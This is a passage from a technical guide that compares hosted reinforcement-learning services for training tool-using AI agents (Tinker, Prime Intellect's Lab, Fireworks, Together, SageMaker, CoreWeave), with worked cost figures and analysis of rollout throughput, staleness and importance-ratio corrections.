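Many harnesses break this property. Prompts for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, normally leave out the reasoning from earlier replies. The model therefore generates its second reply from a history in which its first reply has no reasoning. The trainer must use that same shortened history to compute the right probabilities for the second reply, so it can't put that reply in the same sequence as the full text of the first turn. The cookbook checks for this automatically and starts a new `Datum` whenever the history has changed.

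Consider a rollout of 20 turns with 1,000 tokens each, ignoring the short opening question. If the property holds, the trainer processes 20,000 tokens. Now suppose that the harness puts a line such as "calls remaining: 7" at the top of the prompt and updates it on every turn. No earlier prompt matches a later one any more, so every turn needs its own sequence, and the lengths are 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 20,000:

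1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,000 × 20 × 21 / 2 = 210,000 tokens

This is 10.5 times as many tokens, but the extra 190,000 contain no additional decisions to learn from, because each sequence trains the model only on the newest reply and includes the earlier turns as context. The ratio is (T + 1)/2 for T turns, so it grows as rollouts get longer. Moving the counter to the end of each tool result would avoid the problem.

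Dropping old reasoning is less expensive because it also shortens the history. Suppose each turn has 300 tokens of reasoning, a 100-token tool call and 600 tokens of results. Without the old reasoning, each earlier turn is 700 tokens, and the 20 sequences total 153,000 tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab also describes a compromise, *periodic compaction*, in which the harness keeps all the reasoning for several turns and then removes it at once. Doing this every five turns splits the rollout into four sequences of 5,000, 8,500, 12,000 and 15,500 tokens. They total 41,000 tokens, about twice the minimum, but the longest is shorter than the 20,000-token sequence that results if the harness never removes anything.

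Keeping the reasoning changes the kind of history the model usually receives. Thinking Machines Lab expects models to adapt quickly during reinforcement learning, so this may not matter much. Still, a customer should use the same rule in training and in production, because otherwise the model will receive histories that differ from those it trained on.

### What the difference costs

Tinker charges separately for reading prompts, generating text and training. It discounts parts of a prompt that the sampler has recently processed and still has in its cache. In mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed Inkling 2 Small, one of the company's own models, at $0.30 per million prompt tokens, $0.03 per million cached prompt tokens, $1.00 per million generated tokens and $1.50 per million trained tokens.

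The 20-turn rollout would then cost the following. The first column assumes that the sampler has cached everything except the latest turn. In the second column, the changing line at the top makes the cache useless.

| | History only grows | First line changes every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $0.030 | $0.315 |
| Reading prompts | $0.011 | $0.057 |
| Generating text | $0.008 | $0.008 |
| Total | $0.049 | $0.380 |

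For a run of 51,200 rollouts, the size of Prime Intellect's sample configuration, the totals are about $2,500 and $19,500, so one line in the prompt could add about $17,000 to a customer's bill. These figures exclude the cost of running the tools and assume that rewards differ within every group and that every group goes to the trainer.

Other models differ widely in price. The last two columns give the training cost alone.

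| Model | Total parameters (used per token) | Context length | Training price per million tokens | 20,000 tokens | 210,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B (4B) | 64K | $0.737 | $0.015 | $0.155 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B (5B) | 32K | $0.737 | $0.015 | $0.155 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B (17B) | 64K | $1.50 | $0.030 | $0.315 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B (27B) | 64K | $4.103 | $0.082 | $0.862 |
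| Inkling | 975B (41B) | 64K | $5.61 | $0.112 | $1.178 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B (40B) | 256K | $14.58 | $0.292 | $3.062 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8T (104B) | 256K | $32.00 | $0.640 | $6.720 |

Most of these are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Thinking Machines Lab prices them by the number of weights used per token, so total size is a poor guide to price. Inkling 2 Small has 22 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but costs about a third as much to train.

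Training Inkling 2 Small with a 256K context costs $3.00 per million tokens, twice the 64K price, though the prices for reading and generating stay the same. Even so, keeping old reasoning is usually cheaper than dropping it to fit a rollout into 64K. With the same mix of tokens as before, an 80-turn rollout that keeps everything is 80,000 tokens long, needs the larger context and costs $0.24 to train. Dropping the reasoning on every turn keeps the longest sequence to 56,300 tokens, which fits into 64K, but splits the rollout into 80 sequences that total about 2.3 million tokens and cost $3.44 to train.

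### Limits as of December 2026

Tinker's documentation covers only LoRA training, which starts with `create_lora_training_client`, and gives no equivalent for training all the weights. Customers therefore depend on the company's claim that LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

Customers can choose from open-weight models, including Qwen, Nemotron, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as well as Thinking Machines Lab's own Inkling models. The company released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 and Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. On 20 November it added Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives Inkling a context window of up to a million tokens, but no model in the mid-November price list has a context longer than 256K on Tinker.

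Thinking Machines Lab also retires models, after which customers can no longer train or run them on Tinker. It added Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and had removed it by 12 June 2026, when it also removed all of Tinker's Llama models. According to its *Model Deprecations*, the company retires models when better versions come out or few customers use them, and it tries to give notice and suggest a replacement.

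Retirement does less damage on Tinker than at OpenAI because customers can download any saved checkpoint. The cookbook has guides for exporting it as a separate LoRA add-on, merging it into the full model, or publishing it on Hugging Face. A company can therefore keep using its trained agent on other hardware, but it also needs access to the original model, since a LoRA add-on is useless without it. Inkling 2 Small's weights were still closed when it came out. Thinking Machines Lab promised in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that customers could download their checkpoints once it released the weights, which it planned to do the following week after external safety tests.

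Many customers will need to move a finished agent elsewhere anyway, because Tinker's separate inference service for trained models was still in beta in mid-November and covered only three Inkling models. Thinking Machines Lab asked customers who wanted to use the service in production to join a waiting list.

Request scheduling also affects how fast a job runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* explains that Tinker assigns each job to a pool of machines that trains LoRA add-ons for many customers at once. The pool works in *clock cycles* and can run both `forward_backward` and `optim_step` in a single cycle. A cycle took about ten seconds in late 2025, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Async and Futures*, and a job with no request waiting when a cycle starts misses that cycle.

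The customer's script should therefore send `optim_step` without waiting for the result of `forward_backward`. If it waits, each training step may take an extra cycle, which adds about 17 minutes over 100 steps. This is a small part of the total time for an agent whose rollouts take several minutes each, but it matters more for short tasks.

Early users were concerned about capacity. Thinking Machines Lab says that Tinker now moves processors between models as demand changes, and that customers can send tens of thousands of requests at once without getting stuck in a queue. The customer's own tools would have to keep up with that many rollouts, and for many agents those tools will be slower than Tinker.

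### Running the same script elsewhere

A Tinker script communicates with the service through a small set of functions, so another organisation can implement those functions on different machines. NovaSky, a group at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, released a first version of such an implementation, SkyRL tx, on 6 October 2025, five days after Tinker's launch. In February 2026, NovaSky added the interface to its main training library. According to NovaSky's *SkyRL*, customers can now run any Tinker training script on their own processors.

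In SkyRL tx, according to SkyRL developers Moritz and Griggs, a web server receives the same kinds of requests that Tinker does and records them in a database, which also serves as a queue. An engine groups requests from different users into batches, and a worker runs the calculations. Each engine holds one base model and can train many LoRA add-ons for it, so a university department could share one set of machines much as Tinker's customers do.

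This gives customers some protection against a price rise or the retirement of a model. It also lets an organisation keep its documents entirely on its own hardware, which Tinker can't offer. But the customer has to provide that hardware. At two bytes per weight, Inkling 2 Small needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory before training starts, which is the full memory of 15 processors that have 80 gigabytes each. Qwen3.5-4B needs about 8 gigabytes. Moving is therefore practical for most teams using small models, but for the largest models it would mostly help organisations that already have a cluster.

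*OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes an open-source framework with the same general division of labour as Tinker, but it has its own interface and doesn't run Tinker scripts. The customer writes an environment with `reset` and `step` methods. A client program then submits the job to a scheduler, which finds free processors and starts a training server. The server runs the rollouts and the updates, so the customer has less control over each step than with Tinker. OpenTinker can also train all of a model's weights.

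The evidence for OpenTinker is still basic. Zhu and You trained models on mathematics, geometry problems with images and the board game gomoku, and validation scores rose over time. They set out to check that rewards reach the trainer correctly, and the rising scores show that they do. They didn't compare OpenTinker's speed or results with Tinker's, and they list support for multi-machine clusters as future work.

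Commercial services have moved towards the same design. Baseten, which hosts AI models, uses the names `Datum`, `ModelInput` and `forward_backward` in its Loops service, along with several of the same loss functions. A customer switching from Tinker would still have to change the import lines and check for differences in behaviour. Fireworks AI's *Loss functions* describes a loop that also separates computing gradients from updating the weights, though the customer has to create and shut down the training and sampling machines as well. Together AI's training server offers each stage as a separate web request, though some of the names differ.

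With these services, a customer would have to rewrite the calls to the trainer and sampler, but could keep most of the environment. The search tool, the message history and the scoring code in `SearchEnv` don't depend on who updates the weights. For most agents, these parts also take the longest to build.

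## What changes when the service runs the whole loop in a packaged environment?

With Prime Intellect's Lab, the customer writes a software package containing the tasks, tools and scoring, and Prime Intellect runs it on its own machines next to the sampler and trainer. The customer doesn't have to run tool servers, as with Agent RFT, or a training script, as with Tinker. Lab came out of beta on 7 May 2026. By then, customers had used it for more than 10,000 training runs, according to Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026).

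### What goes into the package

In Prime Intellect's *What is Lab?*, an environment has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a harness, and a *rubric*, which is the set of functions that score a finished rollout. The package is a Python module built with *verifiers*, Prime Intellect's open-source library of ready-made parts for tool use, sandboxes and multi-turn conversations. In the library's older format, the package has a function called `load_environment` that puts the parts together. For the Intel question, it might look like this in pseudocode:

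```
load_environment(split):
    dataset = questions and reference answers for this split
    tools   = [search, list, cat]
    rubric  = 1 if the final answer matches the reference, otherwise 0
    return tool_environment(dataset, tools, rubric)
```

This environment has no `step` method, unlike the `SearchEnv` class for Tinker. The library already contains the code that passes a tool call to the right function, adds the result to the context window and prompts the model to continue. The customer still has to write the search function and the scoring code.

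Customers can also start from somebody else's package. In February 2026, Prime Intellect counted more than 1,000 environments from over 250 creators in its public registry, the Environments Hub. The environments include games, coding tasks, search tasks and versions of well-known benchmarks. A customer should read the scoring code before training on one of these, because the model will learn whatever that code rewards. The customer should also add a version number to the package's name in the configuration file, so that the creator's later edits don't change the task between runs.

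The same package can evaluate any model that has an OpenAI-compatible interface, including closed ones, so a customer can check whether a larger model already does the job before paying to train a smaller one.

### A configuration file, line by line

A short text file describes the training run. The following example uses a fictional package for the financial search task:

```toml
model = "Qwen/Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507"
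batch_size = 256
rollouts_per_example = 8
max_steps = 100

[sampling]
max_tokens = 1024

[[env]]
id = "acme/finance-search"
args = { split = "train" }
max_turns = 11

[[pre_batch_filters]]
type = "zero_advantage"
enforce = true

[eval]
interval = 25

[[eval.env]]
id = "acme/finance-search"
args = { split = "test" }
```

`model` selects the base model, here one with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. When Lab left beta, it offered 14 models from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and Qwen, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Prime Intellect's *End-to-End Training Run* recommends a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters for production runs, so the selection has varied. Customers should check it with `prime train models`.

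The next three lines set the size of the run. A batch of 256 rollouts with 8 per task covers 32 tasks, and 100 training steps use 25,600 rollouts. The tools may have to handle more than that, because Lab by default generates twice as many rollouts as a batch needs in case some are unusable.

`max_tokens` limits each reply, not the whole rollout. With 11 turns, the model could write up to 11,264 tokens.

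The `[[env]]` block names the package and passes `split = "train"` to `load_environment` to select the training questions. Eleven turns allow ten tool calls, one per turn, and a final answer. A customer can add more `[[env]]` blocks to train on several environments at once. In the newer format, each block can have a sampling weight, such as 0.75 for one task and 0.25 for another.

The filter block sets when Lab removes groups that the model learns nothing from because all their rollouts get the same reward. By default, Lab removes them after assembling the batch, so if they make up 40 percent of groups, a batch of 32 shrinks to about 19. The setting in the example removes them earlier, so the batch fills with useful groups, but Lab then has to generate about 53 groups to get 32. According to Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, a customer's filter list replaces the default one. Unless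 the customer lists them again, this file therefore also turns off the default early checks for gibberish and repetition, which only record what they find.

The last two blocks test the model on separate questions every 25 steps. Lab also tests the base model before training, which gives the customer a baseline.

The newer format splits the `[[env]]` block into a harness and a *taskset*, which holds the tasks, tools and rewards. The customer can keep the taskset and replace the library's default harness with an existing agent program, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A company that already uses such a program can then train the model in it. Another setting determines whether the harness runs as an ordinary process or in a sandbox from Docker, Modal or Prime Intellect.

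### What happens after launch

When the customer submits the file, Lab starts an *orchestrator*, a program that schedules the rollouts. It requests text from the sampler, runs the environment's code and tools, scores the finished rollouts with the rubric, and sends batches to the trainer. Each run has its own orchestrator, but many customers share the sampler and trainer, with separate LoRA weights for each run. This sharing lets Prime Intellect charge by the token.

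Prime Intellect's service replaces the sampler's weights while long rollouts are still in progress, so a rollout can start with one version and finish with another. The company's statement that rollouts always come from the latest weights is therefore only roughly true of long rollouts.

During the run, the customer can see the distribution of rewards and read individual rollouts on a dashboard or with a terminal command. Prime Intellect's charts also show each part of the rubric separately, which helps when a score combines correctness with, say, the number of tool calls.

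Running the environment on Prime Intellect's machines makes private data harder to use. With Tinker, the search index for the 2,800 financial documents could stay on the customer's laptop. With Lab, the customer has to include the documents in the package, serve the index from a public address protected by a secret key, or connect Prime Intellect's machines to the customer's own private network. Lab supports private connections through Tailscale, a networking service, but only for enterprise customers.

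### Running the same package elsewhere

The closest alternative is to train on the customer's own hardware. Lab's training software, *prime-rl*, is open source and runs the same environments. The customer has to provide the processors and rename some blocks in the configuration file (`[[env]]` becomes `[[orchestrator.train.env]]`). Prime Intellect's self-hosted version supports full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, while the hosted service trains only LoRA weights.

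Packages from the Hub can also run on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Training with Tinker + Environments Hub (Verifiers)* describes a recipe that loads an installed package by name. In its example, the model learns to reverse text, and the average reward should rise from about 0.4 to 0.6 in 32 steps.

The recipe supports only text-based environments, so it can't train an agent that reads screenshots. Even with text, the same package can give different rewards depending on how the chat is formatted. Some environments check for a marked section of reasoning in the model's reply, but the Qwen3 chat format removes these sections. The scoring code may then penalize the model for omitting reasoning it did write. Thinking Machines Lab advises customers with this problem to change the renderer, the chat format or the environment.

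An environment that runs its tools in a Prime Intellect sandbox presumably still needs a Prime Intellect account when Tinker does the training, and one that uses Docker needs a machine with Docker installed. The Tinker recipe also takes its arguments in the older format, so a customer with a newer package and a special harness should try a few rollouts before planning a long run.

An environment normally exchanges messages with a model, but the trainer needs the tokens and their log-probabilities. When Nous Research connected its Atropos environments to Tinker, it put a component between the environment and the trainer that records the log-probabilities over several turns. It had adapted 13 environments to this component when it announced the connection, and environments that use it need no further changes. A portable environment therefore needs a standard way to record what the model generated,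 as well as portable tools and scoring.

### Fireworks and Together leave the loop to the customer

Fireworks AI used to offer a managed service for agents, described in its *Remote Environment Setup*. The service sent each task to a web address on the customer's server, where the customer's agent ran the whole rollout and called Fireworks for the model's replies. When the agent reported that it had finished, Fireworks retrieved the record of the rollout and scored it with the customer's code.

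By November 2026, Fireworks AI had removed this service. Existing jobs can't run or resume, and the company marked unfinished ones as failed, but customers can still deploy models they already trained. Reinforcement learning now runs only through the Training API, a set of functions that customers call from their own Python script, much as they do with Tinker. Customers who switch can probably keep most of the agent, but they have to move the scoring into the script.

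Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* describes two ways to use the Training API. The serverless version trains LoRA weights on shared machines and charges by the token. The dedicated version can train all the weights, supports more models and longer contexts, and charges by the GPU-hour. Customers must first arrange dedicated access with the company's Fireworks Lab team, which is unrelated to Prime Intellect's Lab.

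Fireworks AI's *Cookbook* includes a worked setup for agents based on Harbor, an open-source system that loads a task, starts a sandbox, checks the result and shuts the sandbox down. The sandbox can be a Docker container or one rented from the company E2B. The agent runs inside the sandbox in one of three supported harnesses: OpenCode, Pi or Mini-SWE-Agent. Because Harbor has its own task format, a customer moving from Lab would probably have to convert their package.

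A small program in each sandbox sits between the harness and the model and records the exact tokens. This addresses the re-encoding problem described earlier. Fireworks offers two modes:

- In `full_history` mode, the default, the harness sends its usual prompt. The program later checks whether the re-encoded history matches the recorded tokens and starts a new training sequence where it can't reconcile them.
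- In `incremental` mode, the program builds each prompt from the exact earlier tokens and encodes only the new messages. This usually produces fewer splits, but the model may receive a slightly different prompt from the one the harness would have sent, and somebody has to verify the method for each model's chat format.

Each split adds to the training cost, and neither mode avoids one when the harness shortens or rewrites the history.

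With Together Post-Training, the customer's script likewise runs the tool calls, in any sandbox. Customers can write their own loss function and download the finished weights. They can train with LoRA or, for some models, update all the weights. Together AI charges by the GPU-minute while the machines are ready, so the customer also pays for the time the machines spend waiting for slow tools. Several LoRA experiments can share one reservation at no extra hourly cost, which helps customers compare reward functions.

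In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny numerical differences between the sampler and trainer can change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token, so the two programs may calculate quite different probabilities from the same weights. A customer's script couldn't easily fix this, but for supported models, Fireworks and Together record which experts the sampler used and make the trainer use the same ones.

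### Amazon and CoreWeave also train multi-turn agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells several kinds of reinforcement fine-tuning, and not all of them suit agents. On Amazon Bedrock, its service for ready-made models, the customer supplies prompts and a reward function, which can be custom code or a judge model. This suits answers that a program can grade without running an agent. For SageMaker, its machine-learning platform, AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* lists multi-turn conversations as a feature that the Nova Forge programme adds to the standard reinforcement fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models.

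SageMaker has offered a separate service for agents since 3 June 2026 (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization*, 2026). It resembles the managed service that Fireworks removed. According to AWS's *Preparing your agent*, SageMaker sends a prompt to the customer's agent. The agent calls the model through SageMaker, runs its own tools for as many turns as necessary, and reports a reward.

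Unlike Agent RFT, SageMaker lets the customer train an existing agent with its own harness. The customer adds a few lines around the agent's main function and points its model calls at SageMaker. The agent can run on AWS's hosting service for agents or on the customer's own servers. It can collect tasks from a queue, so it doesn't need a public address.

Customers can't supply their own training formula, but they have much more choice than with Agent RFT. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* lists three loss functions and nine ways to calculate advantages, including one called `group_based_per_turn`. Customers can also set the clipping limits, a LoRA rank from 16 to 64, and how many training steps old a rollout may be. SageMaker runs at most 96 rollouts at once. By default, each customer can run only one of these jobs at a time, but AWS's *Quotas* says they can request more.

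SageMaker also provides information that Agent RFT customers have to collect themselves. According to AWS's *Training job submission*, SageMaker records each rollout in full, including the model's replies, any reasoning, tool calls and the final reward. It also separately counts the groups in which every rollout scored zero and the groups in which every rollout got the same reward above zero. From these counts, a customer can tell whether a run has stalled because the tasks are too hard or too easy.

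AWS's *Multi-turn reinforcement learning* offers only four models: GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Amazon's own Nova Lite 2.0. Customers who train one of the first three receive the LoRA weights in a standard format. Amazon keeps the weights of Nova models, so a customer who might leave AWS is better off with one of the other three.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI processors, launched Serverless RL on 8 October 2025. *Serverless RL*, from its subsidiary Weights & Biases, describes a service for training multi-turn agents in which customers control the examples, environment, rewards and hyperparameters. Customers use the service through ART, an open-source library. According to Weights & Biases' *Agent Reinforcement Trainer (ART)*, the customer's own code runs the agent and its tools, and gets the model's replies from an OpenAI-compatible endpoint. The service stores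 the trained LoRA weights in the customer's Weights & Biases account.

### What the customer gives up for convenience

Lab customers don't have to write most of the training code, but they have less control over how the model learns. The configuration file has settings for the learning rate and the strength of the LoRA weights, but none for the loss function, the advantage formula or the LoRA rank. Customers also can't give individual tool calls their own advantages, as they can on Tinker. They can only change the rubric, which scores the whole rollout.

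Many customers may never need that control. In its advice on training agents, Fireworks AI considers the choice of algorithm less important than good tasks, accurate rewards and a stable environment. It gives no experiment comparing them, but the advice is plausible because a better loss function won't help if the scoring code marks correct answers wrong. Lab leaves tasks and scoring entirely to the customer. The restrictions matter more to researchers who want to test a training method and to companies whose tools can't leave their own network.

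Customers of a managed service are also more exposed if the company withdraws it, as both OpenAI and Fireworks have shown. Lab's customers have some protection because they could continue with prime-rl on rented processors, but they would have to manage the machines themselves.

| Service | Who runs the loop | Where tools run | What the customer can change in the algorithm | Who keeps the weights |
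|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent RFT | Service | Customer's public endpoints | A few settings; no choice of loss function | OpenAI or Microsoft |
| Tinker | Customer's script | Wherever the script sends the calls | Loss function, advantages and the loop itself | Customer can download them |
| Prime Intellect's Lab | Service | Prime Intellect's machines, sandboxes, or servers the package calls | Group size, learning rate and filters; no choice of loss function | Customer can download LoRA weights |
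| Fireworks Training API | Customer's script | Customer's environment, including Docker or E2B sandboxes | Loss function, rewards and the loop itself | Stored in the customer's Fireworks account |
| Together Post-Training | Customer's script | Customer's choice of sandbox | Loss function, rewards and the loop itself | Customer can download them |
| SageMaker multi-turn RL | Service runs training; customer's agent runs each rollout | AWS's agent hosting or customer's servers | Three loss functions, nine advantage methods and numerical settings | Customer, except for Nova models |
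| CoreWeave Serverless RL | Customer's script, through ART | Customer's own code | Rewards and hyperparameters | LoRA weights stored in the customer's Weights & Biases account |

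## How much does waiting for tools slow training?

A coding agent usually spends much less time running tools than generating text, provided its sandboxes are working properly. Tools become the main delay when the customer's servers can't handle hundreds of simultaneous rollouts, when sandboxes start slowly, or when a few very long rollouts hold up the rest.

### Where the time goes

The duration of one rollout is a simple sum:

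rollout time = environment start-up + (generation + network + tool execution, added up over all turns) + grading

In *synchronous* training, the sampler and trainer take turns. The trainer starts only when every rollout in the batch has finished, so a training step takes as long as the slowest rollout, plus the time to update the weights and send them to the sampler.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, timed these parts while training Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. They used 32 GPUs and a batch size of 128. A step without failures took 366 seconds on average:

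| Part of the step | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 198 |
| Training | 23% | 84 |
| Starting the sandboxes | 15% | 55 |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 |

The agent's commands presumably fall under "everything else", so making them instant would have saved less than a tenth of the step. Sandbox failures slowed individual steps more. Steps in which sandboxes timed out took 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes took up 78 percent of the rollout time in those steps. In the team's production runs at Alibaba, such failures occurred about once every ten steps. At that rate, steps like these would lengthen a run by about 4 percent.

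Network delays added only 0.02 seconds on average, and 1.4 seconds at worst, to each exchange between the model and its environment, though both ran in the company's own clusters. If a round trip over the public internet takes 0.1 seconds, 20 tool calls add two seconds to a rollout.

Sending the new weights can take longer. When this didn't overlap with other work, Gao and colleagues needed 39 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 157 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model. Hosted services that train LoRA weights have far less to send, so the transfer should be short. Grading can also overlap with other work, because a grader can score each rollout as soon as the rollout finishes.

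The split between rollout time and training time varies with the hardware. In *PEARL* (2026), which also covers Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, rollouts took 81.8 percent of total time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training did.

### How fast the customer's servers need to be

A batch of 128 tasks, with 8 rollouts per task and 20 tool calls per rollout, requires 20,480 calls. At 50 calls a second, the rate in Microsoft's preview documentation for Agent RFT, these calls take about 410 seconds. Over 100 training steps, that adds up to more than 11 hours.

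Whether this rate slows training depends on how quickly the model produces calls. Suppose the model takes 8 seconds to generate each turn and the tool takes 2. Each rollout then makes a call every 10 seconds and finishes in 200 seconds, and all 1,024 rollouts make about 102 calls a second. If the tools can handle only 50 a second, calls queue up until each turn takes about 20.5 seconds instead of 10, and the rollouts take 410 seconds.

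*Little's law* gives the capacity the customer needs:

calls in progress = calls per second × seconds per call

At 102 calls a second and 2 seconds per call, the servers must handle about 205 calls at once. A search index may need only one or two machines for this load. If each call fully occupies a processor core, as a test suite might, the customer needs about 205 cores. These figures are averages. A synchronous step starts with a burst because all 1,024 rollouts make their first call at about the same time.

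Extra servers help only when calls are queuing. If the tool itself takes 30 seconds, each turn takes 38 seconds, and the rollouts take 760 seconds no matter how many servers the customer has. The 1,024 rollouts then make only 27 calls a second, well below the 50-call limit. To shorten this step, the customer has to make the tool faster or train the model to call it less often.

The number of tool calls can also change during training. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) report a coding run in which the average rose from 20 to 51 calls per rollout, in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. At 51 calls per rollout, the example above would need about 52,000 calls per step, which would take more than 17 minutes at 50 calls a second. In OpenAI's FinQA run, the model learned to make fewer calls. Customers should watch the call count throughout a run and leave some spare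 capacity.

Sandboxes need different planning because each one usually stays open for the whole rollout, including while the model generates text. The 1,024 simultaneous rollouts here therefore need at least 1,024 sandboxes, even though only about 205 are running a command at any moment. If each sandbox reserves 2 GB of memory, they need about 2 TB in total.

### One slow rollout can hold up the whole batch

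Suppose 1 percent of rollouts take 2,000 seconds and the rest take 200. If rollout times are independent, the chance that a batch of 1,024 contains no slow rollout is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 30,000. Almost every synchronous step therefore takes at least 2,000 seconds, although the average rollout takes 218. If all the rollouts start together, the capacity reserved for them is in use only 11 percent of the time.

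Real workloads can be at least this uneven. In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, Gao and colleagues found that the longest response in each step was always more than five times the average, and the largest number of turns was more than 40 times the average. The longest step took an hour and a half. Chen and colleagues had one rollout take 7,500 seconds.

Customers can reduce this delay without using stale rollouts, but each method has a cost.

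Some training programs generate one turn for every rollout, wait for all the tools to respond, and then generate the next turn, so the slowest tool call delays the whole batch on every turn. Running each rollout independently avoids this without changing what the model learns from, but the software is more complicated.

**Running more rollouts at once** helps when rollouts are waiting for a free slot, but it doesn't shorten the slowest one. The sampler needs GPU memory for each rollout's context, and the sandbox provider must be able to run enough sandboxes at the same time. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 simultaneous rollouts, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. The cause was a resource limit on their account with Modal, the sandbox provider, and the problem went away after Modal raised the limit. A customer should test the intended number of sandboxes before paying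 for a training run.

The program can start more rollouts than the batch needs and stop the rest once enough have finished. This also protects against failed sandboxes, but it wastes computing power. One of Chen and colleagues' runs discarded 60 percent of the rollouts it started. Stopping rollouts early can also bias the batch towards tasks that finish quickly.

**Cutting off long rollouts** can reduce the wait. In the example, a 400-second limit would shorten the rollout phase from 2,000 seconds to 400 and lose only 1 percent of rollouts. That may still be a bad trade if some hard tasks need long rollouts to succeed. AWS treats a rollout on SageMaker as failed after 600 seconds by default, and customers can set this limit from 5 minutes to 24 hours.

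One way to reduce waiting is to pause long rollouts and finish them in a later training step. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a system that does this by dividing each rollout into segments, with limits on the text and tool calls in each. This made training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. For a coding agent, the sandbox has to stay open between segments. The weights have usually changed by the time a rollout resumes, so this method also produces stale rollouts.

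### Training while rollouts are still running

In *asynchronous* training, the sampler and trainer usually run on separate GPUs, and the trainer updates the weights from finished rollouts while the sampler continues with others. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, describes this as the solution everyone had converged on.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, their report on a training system called ROLL Flash, derive upper bounds on the time per step. Let W be the time the generation and training would take if the system could spread them evenly over all the hardware, L the duration of the longest rollout, and α the number of training steps by which a rollout may lag behind. Then:

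synchronous time ≤ W + L

asynchronous time ≤ W + L / (α + 1)

The second bound assumes the best division of hardware between sampler and trainer. With W = 1,000 seconds and L = 2,000 seconds, the synchronous bound is 3,000 seconds. Allowing a lag of one step reduces it to 2,000 seconds, two steps to 1,667, and eight steps to 1,222, so most of the benefit comes from the first few steps. Lu and colleagues found in experiments that a lag of two steps was usually enough to reach the highest speed.

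A slow rollout still delays its own group, because the trainer can't compute the advantages until it has every reward. If each group has eight rollouts and 1 percent of rollouts are slow, about 8 percent of groups contain at least one slow rollout. The other rollouts in those groups become staler while they wait. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates staleness that builds up during generation from staleness that builds up afterwards. The distinction matters because a system that rejects the stalest rollouts may reject more rollouts from hard problems, which take longer to generate.

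When Lab replaces the sampler's weights in the middle of a rollout, the sampler's cache, which holds intermediate calculations for the text so far, still comes from the old weights. tongyx361, in *[WIP] Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, compares three options. The sampler can recalculate the cache with the new weights, which takes time. It can keep the old cache, which is fast but mixes calculations from two versions of the model. Or it can finish the rollout with the old weights, which is consistent but makes the rollout staler.

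A coding agent's sandbox can also be out of date. Chen and colleagues describe rollouts that resumed in a sandbox containing half-finished edits by an older version of the model. The newer version might never have made those edits, but its reward depends on them. The researchers suspected that this contributed to their run's low success rate, but they didn't test it separately.

### How training corrects for stale rollouts

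Stale rollouts contain each choice as often as an older model made it. Suppose that at some point in the Intel task, the older model searches again 80 percent of the time and opens a file 20 percent of the time. After a few updates, the current model would search 40 percent of the time and open a file 60 percent. An uncorrected update on the stale rollouts then gives searching twice as much weight as it should have and opening a file only a third as much.

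The *importance ratio*, the current model's probability divided by the older model's, corrects this:

| Choice | Older model | Current model | Ratio | Stale rollouts | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search again | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Open a file | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The weighted counts match what the current model would do. However, the 20 rollouts that opened a file now count as 60, so luck in those 20 affects the update more.

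An exact correction for a whole rollout would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, which quickly becomes impractical. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent more probability than the older model did, the product is about 21,000. Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio. This is much less noisy, but it doesn't correct for the chance that the current model would have made different choices earlier and never reached that token.

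Systems also limit the ratios or ignore tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. Prime Intellect's prime-rl can choose which tokens to ignore in two ways. The default method, IPO, ignores a token if its old and new probabilities differ by more than 0.3. The optional method, IcePop, keeps a token if the ratio of its new probability to its old one is between 0.2 and 5. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.06, the ratio is 6 and the difference is 0.05, so IcePop ignores the token and IPO keeps it. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.56 and the difference is 0.4, so IcePop keeps the token and IPO ignores it.

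Prime-rl also records which version of the weights produced each token. By default, it ignores tokens more than eight versions old but keeps the newer tokens in the same rollout. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, which avoids discarding a compute-intensive rollout because its first tokens are too old. The report also explains that short rollouts finish first and would fill the early batches of asynchronous training, so its system generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update to give long ones time to finish.

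### Why identical weights can give different probabilities

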